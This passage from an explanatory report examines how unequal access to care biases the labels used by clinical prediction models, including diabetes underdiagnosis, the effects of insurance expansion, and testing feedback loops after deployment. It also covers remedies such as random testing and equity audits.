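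Coverage seems to do less for people who already have a diagnosis. *Determinants of Diabetes Disease Management, 2011–2019* used survey answers from about 511,000 people with diabetes and found that the odds that a provider had checked their HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose over some months) were 4.8% higher after expansion. If 80% had the check before, that is a rise of less than one percentage point. Many insured people also go undiagnosed, according to *Type 2 diabetes detection and management among insured adults*, although it notes that uninsured people are more likely to be undiagnosed than similar people with insurance.

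### Has better access improved a model?

These studies measured testing, treatment and health. None compared how complete patients' medical records were before and after the reform, and apparently no published study has trained or tested a clinical model on both sides of an insurance expansion. Huguet, Angier and colleagues (2017), in *Protocol for the analysis of a natural experiment*, planned to compare diabetes care at community health centers in states that did and did not expand Medicaid. Researchers could use the same design to check whether a model's sensitivity for Black or Hispanic patients rose more in the states that expanded.

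The All of Us study comes closest, but it compared different people at one time, so it can't show how a model's predictions would change if the same person's access improved. Zink and colleagues also added an indicator to their diabetes model of whether each participant had standard care. The AUC did not change, and sensitivity rose only slightly for people who had delayed care. An indicator of poor access apparently can't make up for the information missing from the record because of poor access.

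In *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to estimate how much more care people would use if they had better access. They trained one model on all 55,698 adults in a survey of people aged 45 and over, and another on the 51,277 who reported no unmet need for care, then used both to predict visits for the full sample. The second model predicted 8.9% more outpatient visits than the first overall, 11.4% more for the poorer two-fifths of households and 7.2% more for the rest.

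Much of that result comes from excluding 4,421 people who, judging by the study's averages, had almost no visits. Leaving them out raises the average by 8.6% before anyone fits a model. The calculation is still useful as a rough estimate of the care these people would have used if they had behaved like similar people without unmet need. The rise in predicted hospital admissions among the poorer households is harder to explain, because it was 28% and the exclusion alone would produce a rise of about 12%. The comparison also can't include the effect of better care on health, which might reduce admissions after some years.

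A reform that improved access to care would also make existing models less accurate. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 100 of them. Among the 900 people without a diagnosis, 11.1% have the disease. If doctors diagnose another 60 after a reform, the share falls to 4.8% of the remaining 840. A model trained on the old records would still treat a missing diagnosis as an 11% chance of diabetes, and so overestimate these patients' risk of complications such as kidney failure. A model that predicts new diagnoses would underestimate them in the year when the 60 people get tested.

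Recorded diabetes in the group would rise from 10% to 16% even though nobody had become sicker. If the other group already had good access, the reform could widen the recorded difference between the groups for a while, even as treatment began to narrow the true difference. Researchers who looked only at diagnosis codes might conclude that the reform had failed.

### After a hospital starts using a model

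A model that helps decide who gets a test also affects the labels used to train the next model. In the earlier infection example, 10% of each group were infected, but testing found more of the cases in group 1. Suppose this happened because the hospital tested 900 of every 1,000 people in group 1 and 600 of every 1,000 in group 2, chosen at random. The next year, the hospital uses a model trained on those results.

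| Per 1,000 people in each group | Tests, group 1 | Tests, group 2 | Cases found, group 1 | Cases found, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 900 | 600 | 90 | 60 |
| Second year, tests shared in proportion to predicted risk | 900 | 600 | 90 | 60 |
| Second year, tests for everyone above 7% and a random 5% of the rest | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 5 |

The model estimates a risk of 9% for group 1 and 6% for group 2. If the hospital allocates tests in proportion to these scores, the new data match the old data exactly, so the gap never closes and each year's data seem to confirm that group 1 is at higher risk. If the hospital instead uses a testing threshold of 7%, the gap grows quickly. The next model would estimate group 2's risk at 0.5%, one-twentieth of its true risk.

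A hospital can interrupt this loop by testing some people whatever their score. In the first year, 40 of the 400 untested people in group 2 were infected, but the labels counted all 400 as healthy. Testing 100 of them at random would find about 10 cases, a rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 17%. The results would give the developer correct labels for the kind of patient the model has the least data on, and a way to check estimates from expectation-maximization. Chang and Wiens recommend evaluating a model where the hospital will use it before it affects anyone's care, for example by running it alongside doctors and comparing its predictions with their decisions.

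The same model could help direct tests towards people who have missed them. The hospital would call patients who have a high estimated risk and a low chance of having had the test. But the risk estimate has to come from corrected labels, or the patients who most need the call will be ranked near the bottom. The call helps only if the patient can get to the appointment and pay for it.

Some Medicaid programmes already contact patients who seem likely to need hospital care. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* reports that programmes reaching patients before complications developed have improved health and narrowed differences between racial and income groups. But the risk models behind such programmes usually predict high costs, so they can have the same bias as the spending algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

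*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) estimated how much patients in different ethnic groups would benefit if a diabetes risk model guided their care. Compared with treating everyone as low-risk, a model that included ethnicity narrowed the gap between White patients, who benefited most, and Asian patients, who benefited least.

Health systems can check their own programmes. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how UC Davis Health, which serves about 160,000 patients in California, compared a model's predictions of emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays with what actually happened, by race, gender and neighbourhood. Such an audit can find groups whose risk the model underestimates. It can still miss people who stay at home when they are ill, because it only counts illness that leads to a visit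 or stay. To find them, a health system would have to offer tests outside its clinics to people chosen regardless of whether they had ever been patients there.
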